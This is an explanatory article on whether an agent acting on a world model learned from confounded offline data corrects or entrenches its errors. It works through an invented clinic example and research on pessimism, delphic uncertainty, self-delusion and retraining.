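# Whether acting on a confounded world model corrects it or entrenches it

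## What is a confounded world model, and why can it be confidently wrong?

A world model is an agent's learned predictor of the results of its actions. A household robot's world model might take in a camera image and a proposed arm movement and predict the likely position of a cup a second later. A medical one might take in a patient's chart and a proposed drug and predict the probability of recovery. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) recounts that Kenneth Craik described intelligence in 1943 as building an internal model of the world, which a creature can use to try out actions before it moves. In 1990, Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture brought this idea into reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take.

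Current definitions of a world model vary in detail. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) defines it by function, as a system of any architecture that predicts how the task-relevant parts of the environment may change, given the history so far and, optionally, a candidate sequence of actions. A planner then chooses among the actions. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) argues for keeping the planner and world model separate, because otherwise an engineer cannot tell an incorrect world model from a wrong goal. Confounding is a fault in the world model, so an agent with the right goal and a flawless planner can still choose badly because its predictions are false.

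Often the only plentiful data for training a world model is a record of what other people did, such as hospital files, driving logs or past purchases. Offline reinforcement learning means trying to learn a policy (a rule for choosing actions) from such a fixed dataset, without any new interaction. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) lists healthcare, autonomous driving and recommendation systems as areas where it is useful.

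The people in the records, though, knew things that the records leave out. Linial, Tennenholtz and Shalit (2024), in *Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning with Biased Offline Data and Imperfect Simulators*, mention a driver who acts on eye contact with another driver, and a clinician who acts on how the patient looks, which nobody wrote down. An unrecorded variable that influenced both the action and its outcome is a confounder. Good record-keeping can't be expected to remove every confounder. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) notes that recording every relevant factor can be expensive or impossible.

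### Seeing an action and imposing it

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist behind much of modern causal inference, introduced notation that distinguishes observing an action from imposing it. The observational distribution, P(y | a), describes the outcomes y among recorded cases with action a. The interventional distribution, P(y | do(a)), describes the outcomes that would occur if someone imposed a regardless of the hidden variable. Deciding what to do requires the interventional distribution, but a confounded world model uses the observational one in its place. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) states that an observational predictor "is not automatically an interventional world model".

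According to *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026), the distribution of outcomes observed after an action matches the distribution that choosing the action would produce if the agent's predictions take in the complete state along with the action, and if no hidden variable influences both the action and its result. An ordinary predictor can then learn the effects of actions from logs without causal methods, provided that the logs cover the relevant actions and states. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) says that fully instrumented simulators and many tabletop robots meet these conditions, because their logs contain everything the controller knew when it acted. World models learned from videos of people do not meet them. The videos don't record the person's actions, so a second model has to guess them, and the recorded history differs from the information the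 person acted on. Such a model may forecast very well what usually happens next and still be wrong about what would happen if the person did something else.

### The clinic example

A small invented clinic makes the gap concrete. It has two treatments, A and B, for one illness. Half of its patients have the illness severely and half mildly. The doctors can tell which at a glance, but the chart has no field for it. Under A, 50% of severe patients and 90% of mild ones recover. Under B, 30% of severe patients and 80% of mild ones do. So A is the better treatment for every patient who walks in. If the clinic imposed one treatment on everybody, the recovery rates would be:

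P(recovery | do(A)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70

P(recovery | do(B)) = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55

The doctors never did that. They kept A mostly for the patients who looked worst, and gave it to 80% of the severe and 20% of the mild. Out of 1,000 patients, this is what ends up on file:

| Treatment | Severe patients | Mild patients | Recoveries | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400, of whom 200 recover | 100, of whom 90 recover | 290 of 500 | 0.58 |
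| B | 100, of whom 30 recover | 400, of whom 320 recover | 350 of 500 | 0.70 |

The two middle columns are invisible to anyone who works from the charts. What remains is a table in which B beats A by 12 percentage points, although A is better for severe and mild patients alike. (Statisticians know the reversal as Simpson's paradox. That 0.70 is both the true rate for A and the recorded rate for B is a coincidence of the numbers.)

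Of the patients on A, 80% are severe, compared with 50% in the clinic as a whole, and under A a severe patient's chance of recovery is 0.4 lower than a mild patient's. The recorded rate for A is therefore 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 below the true rate. Only 20% of the patients on B are severe, and under B a severe patient's chance of recovery is 0.5 lower than a mild patient's, so the recorded rate for B is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 above the true rate.

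The records would mislead more if the doctors had sorted their patients more strictly. With a 90/10 split, A goes to 450 severe and 50 mild patients, of whom 225 + 45 = 270 recover, a rate of 0.54. B goes to 50 severe and 450 mild patients, of whom 15 + 360 = 375 recover, a rate of 0.75. The true rates are still 0.70 for A and 0.55 for B, because they don't depend on how the doctors assign treatments. If a share p of the severe patients and 1 − p of the mild patients receive A, the recorded rates are 0.9 − 0.4p for A and 0.3 + 0.5p for B, so B's recorded rate is higher than A's when p is above two thirds.

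At p = 0.5 the same formulas give 0.70 and 0.55, the correct values. The chart still omits severity, but the doctors' decisions don't depend on it, so the omission doesn't bias the comparison. Linial and colleagues stress this distinction between hidden confounding and mere partial observability. A missing variable biases the comparison when the decisions in the data depended on it.

Their own demonstration resembles the clinic example. A hidden variable z equals 1 in two thirds of cases. The better action succeeds with probability 1/2 when z = 1 and 1/4 when z = 0, while the worse action succeeds with probability 1/3 and 1/6. But whoever produced the data took the worse action whenever z = 1 and the better one whenever z = 0. The recorded success rates are therefore 1/3 for the worse action and 1/4 for the better, and a learner that relies on them picks the worse action however much data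 it has. The true averages are 5/18 for the worse action and 5/12 for the better. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses a medical example, in which a physician chooses doses based on a patient's unrecorded sensitivity, and notes that standard offline methods assume such confounding is absent.

An engineer who ran the usual check, training the clinic's model on some charts and testing its predictions on the rest, would find nothing wrong. For patients on B, the model predicts a 70% recovery rate, and 70% of them recovered.

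### What the pessimist's penalty measures

Engineers who work with fixed datasets take a standard precaution against wrong estimates. Rashidinejad and colleagues illustrate the need for it with a simple example. Suppose the best action always gives a reward of 1/2, while each of the others gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If one of the worse actions appears in the records only once, and happened to return 1 that time, its recorded average is 1 and a naive learner will choose it.

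Pessimism guards against such flukes by scoring each action below its estimated value, by more the less certain the estimate is. For rewards between 0 and 1, their version is

score(a) = r̂(a) − b(a), with b(a) = √[ log(2K/δ) / (2N(a)) ]

Here r̂(a) is the average recorded reward of action a, N(a) is the number of times a was recorded, K is the number of actions, and δ is the small probability of error the designer will tolerate. An action with no records gets an estimate of 0 and a penalty of 1. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far the average of N independent draws is likely to be from the mean of their distribution. The bound is proportional to 1/√N, so quadrupling the number of records halves the penalty.

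With 500 records of each treatment at the clinic and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.066, and the scores are 0.514 for A and 0.634 for B. With 50,000 records of each, the penalty drops to 0.0066 and the scores rise to 0.573 and 0.693. Because the doctors used both treatments equally often, the two penalties are always equal and B always scores higher. The score is meant to be a cautious lower bound on how well a treatment works, but if B's recorded average is 0.70, its score exceeds the true value of 0.55 from the 98th record onwards. Each further record moves the score closer to 0.70.

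The mathematics is correct. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the distance between a sample and the population it came from, which here is the set of patients to whom these doctors would give B. Rashidinejad and colleagues define the value of an action, in the simplest case, as the expected reward in the data given that action. Without confounding, this is what the action is worth. In the clinic, it is 0.70 for B, and their guarantee holds for that number even though nobody should be using it. The same is true in problems with many steps, where the penalty in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) also covers the uncertainty from approximating values with the data.

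Designers can seldom just count the relevant records when they use large neural networks, so they often train several models and use their disagreement to measure uncertainty. *UNIQ* (2026) describes MOPO, a 2020 algorithm that subtracts a multiple of the spread among an ensemble of models from the reward. The spread tends to be small near the training data and large in unfamiliar territory, so it is a sensible way to detect a shortage of data, but it does not detect confounding. Ten networks trained on the same clinic charts will all settle near 0.70 for B.

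Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, explain why this kind of agreement is poor evidence. The members of a typical ensemble train on the same dataset and differ only in their random seed, which sets their starting weights and the order in which they see the examples. The spread of their predictions therefore measures the influence of the seed. On an artificial curve-fitting task, they compared a ten-member ensemble with a reference built from 20 fresh datasets, with ten seeds for each, and found that the ensemble's spread was too small. In one region, regularisation, which is meant to keep a network from memorising noise, had pulled the members away from the true curve, yet the ensemble's uncertainty estimate stayed low. They advise treating such estimates as lower bounds.

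That bias came from regularisation, so applying the lesson to confounding is an inference, but a short one, because an error that every member shares does not show up in the disagreement between members, whatever its source. Confounding is in one way harder to detect, since even the reference with its 20 fresh datasets would not reveal it. The same doctors would slant every new batch of charts in the same direction.

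### Two clinics, one set of records

A different uncertainty measure would not solve this problem. Imagine a second clinic where patients do not differ in severity. A cures 58% of patients, B cures 70%, and the doctors choose between them by coin toss. Out of 1,000 patients, this clinic will record on average 290 recoveries and 210 failures under A, and 350 recoveries and 150 failures under B, exactly as the first clinic does. B is the right treatment in the second clinic and A in the first, but no statistic computed from the charts can distinguish the clinics, because their charts are the same.

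Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, build an example of this form and draw the general conclusion. Two kinds of uncertainty are familiar in machine learning: aleatoric, from randomness in the world, and epistemic, from a shortage of data. Confounding adds a third, the variation among all the hidden worlds that would have produced the same records. They call it delphic uncertainty, and show that it remains when the data are infinite and the world contains no randomness. (They also turn it into a penalty of its own.)

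They then looked for delphic uncertainty in a simulation of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The simulated doctors knew whether a patient was diabetic, but the dataset did not include this information. Epistemic uncertainty fell as the dataset grew, but delphic uncertainty did not. Delphic uncertainty rose as the doctors' choices depended more on diabetes, and it was highest for vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, because they were the only treatment that diabetes confounded.

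Pace and colleagues measure the strength of confounding by Γ, the ratio of the recorded decision-maker's probability of taking an action under one value of the hidden variable to the probability under another. Γ equals 1 when there is no confounding. The clinic has Γ = 4 with the 80/20 split and Γ = 9 with the 90/10 split. Both values are moderate compared with those from the paper's second dataset, which covers over 33,000 stays in intensive care. Hiding the patients' age in that dataset gave Γ = 48, and hiding 14 variables together gave about 200.

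On that dataset, with none of the 14 variables hidden, a pessimistic method called Conservative Q-Learning scored 68.2 and plain imitation of the doctors scored 65.4. With all 14 hidden, they scored 59.3 and 59.6. Some of the fall must be due to the loss of useful information, which hurt both methods, but Conservative Q-Learning fell further and lost its whole advantage over imitation. This is a rough comparison, and the scores are statistical estimates made using the hidden variables, without treating new patients.

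### A floor under the error

More records do not help, and Song and Cai (2027) prove in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, an October 2026 preprint for a conference in May 2027, that a better predictor cannot help either. They study language-model agents that work through separate modules, such as the payment and shipping services of an online shop. The agent's world model predicts the next state X′ of one module from the observed state X of the whole system and an action a on some module. A hidden variable influences both which action occurs in the logs and the value of X′.

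Let F be the best possible predictor for the logged data, in the sense of the smallest average squared error with unlimited observations. Now let the agent impose a. The theorem states that the average squared error of F under this intervention is at least

E ‖ E[X′ | X, do(a)] − F(X, a) ‖²

which is the squared distance between the true average result of imposing the action and the result that F predicts. The proof takes a few lines. Song and Cai split the error into the scatter of outcomes around their true interventional average and the distance from that average to the prediction. The cross term between the two averages out to zero, the scatter cannot be negative, and the distance is left as a floor. More logs or a larger network would only bring a learner closer to F, and F has this error already.

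The same arithmetic applies to the clinic. Under do(B), outcomes have mean 0.55 and variance 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. Predicting 0.70 instead of 0.55 adds 0.15² = 0.0225, for an expected squared error of 0.27. The mistake that makes the agent choose the wrong treatment for everyone therefore accounts for only about a twelfth of its squared error, and a developer who watched only the average error could easily take it for noise.

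The theorem's general inequality holds for squared error and for a predictor that has learned from observation alone. Its floor can be zero, and is zero wherever seeing an action and imposing it lead to the same average. Song and Cai show that for one family of systems, in which all effects are linear and all noise is Gaussian, the floor equals γ²‖Vμ‖², which is strictly positive unless γ or Vμ is zero. Here γ is the strength of the hidden variable's effect, V describes how that effect enters the module, and μ is the shift in the hidden variable's expected value between seeing the action and imposing it. The clinic's 0.3 × 0.5 has the same structure, since it multiplies a shift in the share of severe patients by how much severity worsens the outcome.

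They also ran a simulation in which they set the strength of the confounding, γ, by hand. As γ went from 0 to 1, the squared error of the observational model under intervention rose from 0.043 to 16.309, while that of a causal model stayed near 0.040. The causal model was given the true causal structure, so the comparison measures the error due to confounding but offers little evidence of what a learner could achieve. The gap between the models grew from 1.259 to 4.764 as they predicted further ahead, because each prediction builds on the last. In a test where the observed data partly revealed the hidden variable, the gap shrank from 0.254 to 0.132 as the data revealed more of it.

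The agent may still be able to correct its error. The theorem applies to a predictor that learns only from observation, and *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes learning tasks mainly by how the learner interacts with its environment and what structure it assumes. An agent in charge of the clinic interacts in a new way, by choosing the prescriptions. It cannot see which patients are severe, so its prescriptions cannot depend on severity. Its model's estimate is 0.70 for B and 0.58 for A, so it prescribes B to everyone and records what happens. Will it discover its model's error from those results?

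## Why would acting on the model correct it, and has it done so in experiments?

In the clinic, acting on the model will correct it. The agent gives its favourite treatment to severe and mild patients alike, so it can learn from its own records what that treatment does when everyone receives it.

The general argument takes two lines. Let u be the hidden variable. In any set of records,

P(y | a) = Σᵤ P(y | a, u) P(u | a)

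If the choice of a does not depend on u, then P(u | a) = P(u), and so

P(y | a) = Σᵤ P(y | a, u) P(u) = P(y | do(a))

Severe cases made up 20% of the patients the doctors gave B, but they make up 50% of the patients the agent gives B. That is the same share as in the clinic as a whole. This change alone turns the recorded 0.70 into the true 0.55. The agent doesn't have to measure severity for this to work, or even have a variable for it.

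The agent expects 70% of its patients on B to recover, but only 55% do. Retraining on these patients lowers its estimate for B to 55%, below its 58% estimate for A, so it switches to A. It expects 58% of the patients on A to recover, but 70% do. Both estimates are now correct, and the agent stays with A. The agent tried A because the estimate from the charts, though too low, was still above 55%. If it had been below 55%, the agent would have stayed with B.

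Acting on the model corrects it only if someone records whether the patients recovered and an engineer retrains the model on the results, and a real clinic might not do both. A model that isn't retrained will keep predicting 70% recovery for B however many patients fail to recover. Retraining also corrects the predictions only for the actions the agent takes, since patients on B provide no information about A.

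The independence of the choice from the hidden variable is easy to lose. Suppose the agent recommends B for everyone, but the doctors may overrule it, and do so for one severe patient in ten. Out of 1,000 patients, 50 severe ones then get A, and 25 of them recover, a rate of 0.50. The other 950 get B. They include 450 severe patients, of whom 135 recover, and 500 mild ones, of whom 400 recover, for a rate of 0.563. An agent that learns from these records sees B ahead by six points and keeps recommending it. Rarer overrides wouldn't help, because everyone who gets A through an override is severe, so the rate for A stays at 0.50 however few of them there are. (Grouping patients by what the agent recommended, whatever they received, largely solves this. The rate for a recommendation of B is then 0.56, which is close to the truth and below 0.58.)

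Leaked information can also reintroduce confounding. If the agent's choices respond to a photograph of the patient that isn't kept for retraining, they again depend on severity in a way that the records don't show. Including the photograph in the retraining data avoids this problem, because P(y | a, x) = P(y | do(a), x) as long as the choice depends on u only through the recorded inputs x.

### The weight of the old records

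In the run above, the engineer retrained the model only on the agent's own patients. In practice, adding the new data to the old is a natural choice. Karwowski and Douglas's mathematical study of retraining, *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025), gives the example of letting the model act, collecting the results and retraining on the enlarged dataset.

At the clinic, the old charts contain 500 patients on B, of whom 350 recovered. After m new patients on B, the pooled estimate is

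(350 + 0.55m) / (500 + m)

and it drops below 0.58 only when m is greater than 2,000. The agent thus needs more than four new cases for each old one. Over those 2,000 patients, giving B instead of A costs about 300 recoveries. A clinic with a longer history would pay more, because 50,000 old cases of B would take 200,000 new ones to outweigh.

The ratio of four is the distance the estimate has to fall to reach the threshold, 0.70 − 0.58 = 0.12, divided by the distance of the true rate below the threshold, 0.58 − 0.55 = 0.03. It is very sensitive to how strictly the doctors sorted their patients. If they had given A to 70% of the severe and 30% of the mild patients, the agent would need only 0.43 new cases for each old one. With an 85/15 split, it would need 16.5.

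After the switch, the agent no longer prescribes B, so its pooled estimate for B stays permanently just under 0.58, three percentage points too high. The estimate for A rises from 0.58 to 0.64 after 500 new patients and continues towards 0.70. The agent ranks the treatments correctly, which is enough to choose between them but not to tell a patient who can't take A what to expect from B.

An engineer can keep the old records from slowing the correction by discarding them, or by marking who made the decision in each record so that the model can learn from the agent's cases separately.

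### Treating one's own action as evidence

A model that confuses its own choices with an expert's can also make errors within a single case, before any retraining. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with a game in *Shaking the foundations*. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

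In these records, every opened box contains the prize, so P(prize | a) = 1, which is correct as a prediction about the expert. Suppose the model now picks box 1 at random. If it treats this pick as it would the expert's, Bayes' rule gives probability 1 that the prize is in box 1, and would have done the same for box 2. If it treats the pick as an intervention, the pick is no evidence about the arrangement, so each arrangement keeps its probability of one half and P(prize | do(a)) = 1/2, which is correct.

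This error is known as self-delusion or auto-suggestive delusion. At the clinic, an agent that chose A by coin toss and then made this error would infer from its own prescription that the patient was severe with probability 0.8, because 80% of the doctors' patients on A were severe. The correct probability is still 0.5.

An agent can make this mistake, self-delusion, even with a perfect model of the illness, because the fault is in how it updates its beliefs about the current patient. Retraining addresses a different fault, confounding in what the model has learned from many past patients. Ortega and colleagues state in a footnote that self-delusion is unrelated to observational confounding. In a game with one move, both produce the same wrong number, because the agent uses P(y | a) instead of P(y | do(a)). The difference matters when a case has many steps and the agent's early choices distort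 how it interprets later evidence.

In their second example, a player repeatedly chooses among five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The recorded expert knew which machine was best and chose it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. A model of this expert then played six runs of 20 rounds without being told which machine was best. In three runs it treated its own past choices as evidence about which machine was best, and in the other three it treated them as interventions. When it treated them as evidence, it settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. In one of those two, it chose machine 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds and won five times. When it treated them as interventions, it was mostly choosing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

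Six runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic behind them is general. An expert is six times as likely to choose a machine if it is the best one (0.6 against 0.1). A loss is a third as likely on the best machine as on another (0.25 against 0.75). If a model chooses machine 3, loses, and counts its own choice as evidence, it multiplies its odds on machine 3 against any other machine by 6 × 1/3 = 2. If it instead treats the choice as an intervention, only the loss counts as evidence, which correctly cuts the odds to a third.

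If the expert had been less reliable, choosing the best machine 30% of the time and each of the others 17.5%, a loss would have lowered the odds even in the deluded model, because 1.7 × 1/3 is less than 1. According to *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022), the delusion is large when most of the evidence about the hidden variable comes from the expert's choices, and small when most of it comes from how the world responds. The delusion is therefore large when the expert is decisive and the world is noisy.

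Within a case, the remedy is to leave the agent's own choices out of the update. That requires a model that separates the hidden variable from the choices it influenced, and a network trained to continue sequences may not have one. Ortega and colleagues suggest treating a symbol x and its imposed version do(x) as different symbols. The drawback is that a history of three binary symbols can then take 64 forms instead of 8, and the network has to learn each of them.

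They propose teaching a network the imposed versions by having the expert present during training. The agent makes its own move, the expert reveals what the right move would have been, and the game continues from the agent's move. Recordings can't replace the expert. Once the agent's move differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer applies, and another recording that begins with the agent's move may come from a game in which the hidden variable had a different value. Even a dataset that contains every possible sequence has this problem.

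They also describe a case where more training makes things worse. A language model's actions are the words it writes. If a developer trains the next model on web pages that include this text, the training will "only confirm the model's biases", because the new data contain the model's actions but not their effects. At the clinic, this would be like adding the agent's prescriptions to the charts and filling in the outcomes from its own predictions, so that the charts showed B curing 70% of these patients too.

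### Retraining on real outcomes

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, use feedback from the environment instead of the expert. Their example is a trader who knows whether a stock is about to rise, and buys or sells accordingly. A model trained on the trader's records, which omit this knowledge, learns that every trade makes a profit. When the model trades on its own, it buys and sells at random and predicts a profit each time, but is right half the time.

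An appendix gives the proof that retraining removes the error. Suppose that the hidden observation o has distribution P(o), the expert takes action a with probability π(a | o), and the world then moves to state s with probability τ(s | a, o). A model trained on the records without o learns

Q(s | a) = Σₒ τ(s | a, o) P(o) π(a | o) / P(a)

The last factor, π(a | o)/P(a), reflects the expert's knowledge. For treatment B at the clinic it is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for severe patients and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for mild ones, which gives 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.70. When the model acts for itself, it chooses a without access to o. The factor becomes 1, and the new data follow

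Q(s | a) = Σₒ τ(s | a, o) P(o)

which is 0.55 for B. A model retrained on these data learns the correct distribution. With several steps, the result holds for each observable history, provided that P(o) becomes the probability of o given that history.

Nobody needs to see the hidden observation o for this, but Douglas and colleagues stress that someone must be able to guarantee that o is random with respect to the action. The overruling doctors break this guarantee. The proof also assumes that the retrained model fits the new data exactly, so it doesn't cover how many new cases this takes or what happens when an engineer mixes them with old ones.

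The paper's main convergence theorem concerns a different fault, which Douglas and colleagues call predictor-policy incoherence. This fault can occur without a hidden variable. The model misestimates the value of its options because it predicts that its own later moves will be as poor as those of the players it learned from. In their card game, a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and all other sequences lose. Among random players, only a quarter of those who start with a diamond win, so two thirds of the winners started with a heart. A model that imitates the winners will therefore start with a heart two thirds of the time, although the best strategy is to pick a diamond every time.

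Retraining fixes this. After one round of imitating winners, the model always follows a first diamond with two more, so a diamond start now wins every time. If it again imitates the winners among its own games, the share of diamond starts goes from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9. The theorem states that such a sequence converges to an optimal policy if the initial policy has full support, which means that it gives every action in every state some probability above zero. The proof for a single step shows why this matters. After k rounds, the probability of an action is proportional to

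π₀(a) × P(reward | a)ᵏ

so a better action gains on a worse one by the same factor each round, but an action that starts at zero stays there.

The formula suggests that an agent that imitates successful treatments would also come to favor A at the clinic, though more slowly than the agent that switched outright. Of the 640 patients who recovered under the doctors, 290 had taken A, so the agent starts by giving A to 45% of its patients, chosen at random. The doctors had given it to 50%, so the confounded records have lowered A's share even though A is the better treatment. But each time the agent retrains on its own recovered patients, the odds that it gives A are multiplied by the ratio of the true recovery rates, 0.70 to 0.55. A's share rises to 51%, then 57%, and reaches 88% after nine rounds. Because the agent never stops using A, this correction doesn't depend on A's recorded rate being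 above 0.55.

Karwowski and Douglas prove in their follow-up that the expected reward never falls from one round of such retraining to the next. They too need full support to prove that the limit is optimal. A greedy agent lacks full support because it always takes the action its model rates best.

### A padlock and a board game

Douglas and colleagues tested the removal of delusion on a simulated padlock with 15 switches. The first ten digits of the code are the same in every game and the last five are random. The training data come from experts who know the full code and never need more than 15 moves, so a model trained on them can learn the first ten digits but not the last five. It also learns that the lock opens once an expert has set the last switches.

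They trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on the experts' games. They then let it play and trained it further on its own games, labelled as failures when it had not found the code. To measure delusion they compared the model's predicted probability that the lock would open with the true probability, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree. (A forecaster who is certain of an event whose real chance is one in four is at a divergence of ln 4, or 1.386, from the truth.)

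| Model | Delusion measure | Games in which it opened the lock |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the experts' games | 1.3863 | 16.3% |
| Then trained further on its own games | 0.1773 | 17.1% |
| Trained only on random play | not measured | 0.05% |

Retraining removed most of the model's false confidence but barely increased how often it opened the lock, from 16.3% to 17.1% of games. The unrounded percentages exactly match 1,667, 1,746 and 5 successes in 10,240 games. If the test was that size, the increase is about one and a half standard errors and could be chance.

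The small gain is less surprising once the combinations are counted. Experts have no reason to touch a switch twice. A player who copies this habit and flips the last five switches one after another passes through only 6 of their 32 combinations, so they open the lock at most 18.75% of the time. Both models score just below that. A player who had fully absorbed the lesson would go on to try the remaining combinations, and Douglas and colleagues expect retraining to encourage this, because the model now has information about which of its games succeeded. In the main experiment, the model learned that it might have failed, but not much about what to do next. At the clinic, by contrast, correcting the estimate for B immediately changes which treatment the agent prefers.

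The bottom row of the table shows that without the experts' data, the model did about as well as someone flipping switches blindly. Douglas and colleagues therefore recommend training on confounded records first and on the model's own experience second. The model can easily learn the structure of a task from the records, then lose the delusion with a smaller amount of its own experience.

In a simplified version with three known and three unknown digits, the model's prediction error settled at a higher level during retraining than it had on the experts' games. This is expected, because the model's own success is harder to predict than the experts' was. A developer who judged progress by prediction error would therefore have mistaken the correction for a setback.

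Their other experiment used tic-tac-toe and tested incoherence, so it had no hidden confounder. They trained a transformer with 2.68 million parameters on all 255,168 possible games. They then asked it to play as if it were going to win, recorded 10,000 of its games against a random opponent, and retrained it on them. They did this twice. With a win worth 1 and a draw 0.5, its average score when it moved first rose from 0.71 to 0.82 and then to 0.83. When it moved second, its score rose from 0.62 to 0.68 and stayed there, although it always moved first in the games used for retraining. Without the instruction to win, retraining raised its score from 0.57 to 0.77 when it moved first, but its score when it moved second fell from 0.33 to 0.32. The measure of incoherence did not fall steadily. For the first player, it fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63, which is compatible with a theorem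 that guarantees a decline only in the limit.

The padlock game is therefore the only direct experimental evidence that acting corrects a confounded model. It is a clean test because the experimenters know exactly what was hidden and can compute the true probabilities. Its conditions also favour correction, since the code is random in each game, nobody intervenes, the lock signals every success, and the model rates no action so low that it never tries it.

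### Larger models

Douglas and colleagues suggest experiments on full-scale language models as a next step. In the follow-up, Karwowski and Douglas used 140 random decision problems, each with 4 to 122 states, and still list sequence models trained on a game such as chess as future work. Research from 2025 and 2026 on large models touches on related questions.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models long tasks, with the plan and knowledge they needed, so that any failure would be in execution. The models made more mistakes when their context contained their own earlier mistakes. Making the models larger did not reduce this effect, but letting them reason before answering did. A model with auto-suggestive delusion would behave similarly, because it would continue from its own errors as if a competent person had written them. But the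 experiment hides no variable from the model, and other explanations would also fit, such as a general tendency to continue a text in the style in which it began.

*Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) compares training methods on questions about causal inference. Models trained by online reinforcement learning, which uses scores on answers the model has just produced, averaged 89.6% on a version of the test without instructions. Offline reinforcement learning reached 30.9%, and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates given answers, reached 39.5%. However, the test measures how well a model solves stated problems. A model could answer every textbook question about confounding and still be unable to tell from the clinic's charts that severity existed, though it could suspect that something was missing.

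### Causal confusion and scale

AI alignment researchers have debated what this means for very large models. Those who worry argue that developers train such models mostly offline, on a fixed collection of other people's text and decisions, and then use them to act. More data of the same kind would not help. If a developer pooled the charts of a thousand clinics, the model would learn the clinics' average prescribing habits, and an agent that imposed treatments at any one clinic would still be using the wrong distribution.

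Compression cannot distinguish the two clinics, because their charts are identical. If anything, the false explanation is shorter, since it has no hidden variable. This limits the reply that accidental correlations should drop out as models grow. The reasoning behind that reply is that a network has to compress its data to predict well, and a patchwork of accidental correlations takes more space to store than the causal structure that generated them.

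The reply is much stronger for a model also trained on other text, which might include a randomised trial of A and B or a doctor's remark that A is for the worst cases. People learn most of their science passively, from books rather than from their own experiments. A large model can likewise learn a great deal about causes from tests that other people ran and wrote down, but it can at best guess at one clinic's unwritten habits.

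*Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress*, a forum post that describes its argument as tentative, starts from the same worry: models learn from static data, but acting well requires P(X | do(A)). It concludes that letting models predict the results of their own interactions should bring further progress. Commenters objected that this is one untested proposal among many, that models learn far less from each example in reinforcement learning than in training on text, and that text is unusually rich in useful abstractions. One pointed out that the study of world models that prompted the post also used a fixed offline dataset.

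Developers already do some training of this kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's outputs and the developer trains the model on the ratings. Douglas and colleagues suggest that this method may work partly because it removes delusions. Whether it also corrects confounding depends largely on what the rater knows. A rater who approves of a prescription has not recorded whether the patient recovered, and a rater who has read the same charts as the model will approve of B.

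Sceptics also question how thorough the correction would be, suspecting that further training on new data merely replaces the old accidental correlations with new ones. The clinic example lends them some support. After its correction, the agent accurately predicts that A cures 70% of the current mix of patients, but its model still leaves out the effect of severity. If an epidemic raised the share of severe patients from 50% to 80%, A's cure rate would fall to 58% and B's to 40%, and the agent's predictions would be wrong again. It would still choose A, because A is better for both kinds of patient. If each treatment were better for a different kind of patient, a change in the mix could make its choice wrong too.

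### What general competence requires

The boldest reply is that a very capable agent can't be causally confused, almost by definition, because a confused agent would fail at too many things. A theorem in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) lets us check this claim.

They consider an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, in which every state is reachable from every other and the probabilities don't change over time. The agent receives goals that consist of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or alternatives between such sequences. It has a failure rate δ if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem states that anyone who can observe how the agent responds to different goals can work out each transition probability P of the environment, with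 an error of at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The proof works by giving the agent a choice between incompatible goals and observing which one it pursues. At the clinic, an examiner could announce that 100 patients will receive B and ask the agent to bet on either at most k recoveries or more than k. As k rises, a competent agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k" at about k = 55, which shows that the true recovery rate is near 0.55. An agent that relied on the doctors' charts would switch near 70, so at k = 65 it would bet on more than 65 recoveries and almost always lose.

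The clinic fits the theorem's assumptions if each patient is a new random draw, because the agent then sees everything that carries over from one patient to the next. With P = 0.55 and δ = 0.1, the bound drops below 0.15, the size of the confounding error, at n = 26. An agent that came within 10% of the best possible success rate on all goals of up to 26 steps could not be wrong about B by that much. The theorem supports the reply to this extent.

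The theorem assumes that an agent is competent and does not explain how it becomes so. A confounded agent doesn't meet this assumption, and the theorem gives no reason to think it ever will. Richens and colleagues list confounding among the obstacles to learning an accurate model and conclude that some online learning will be necessary. In their experiments, the agents learned from random actions, which no hidden variable can confound.

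The guarantee is also weak for rare transitions, where the bound allows an error that is large compared with the probability itself. It doesn't ensure that an agent knows which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, because the agent can be optimal for every goal by planning with their joint probabilities alone. The agent needs that knowledge when the environment changes, as in the epidemic.

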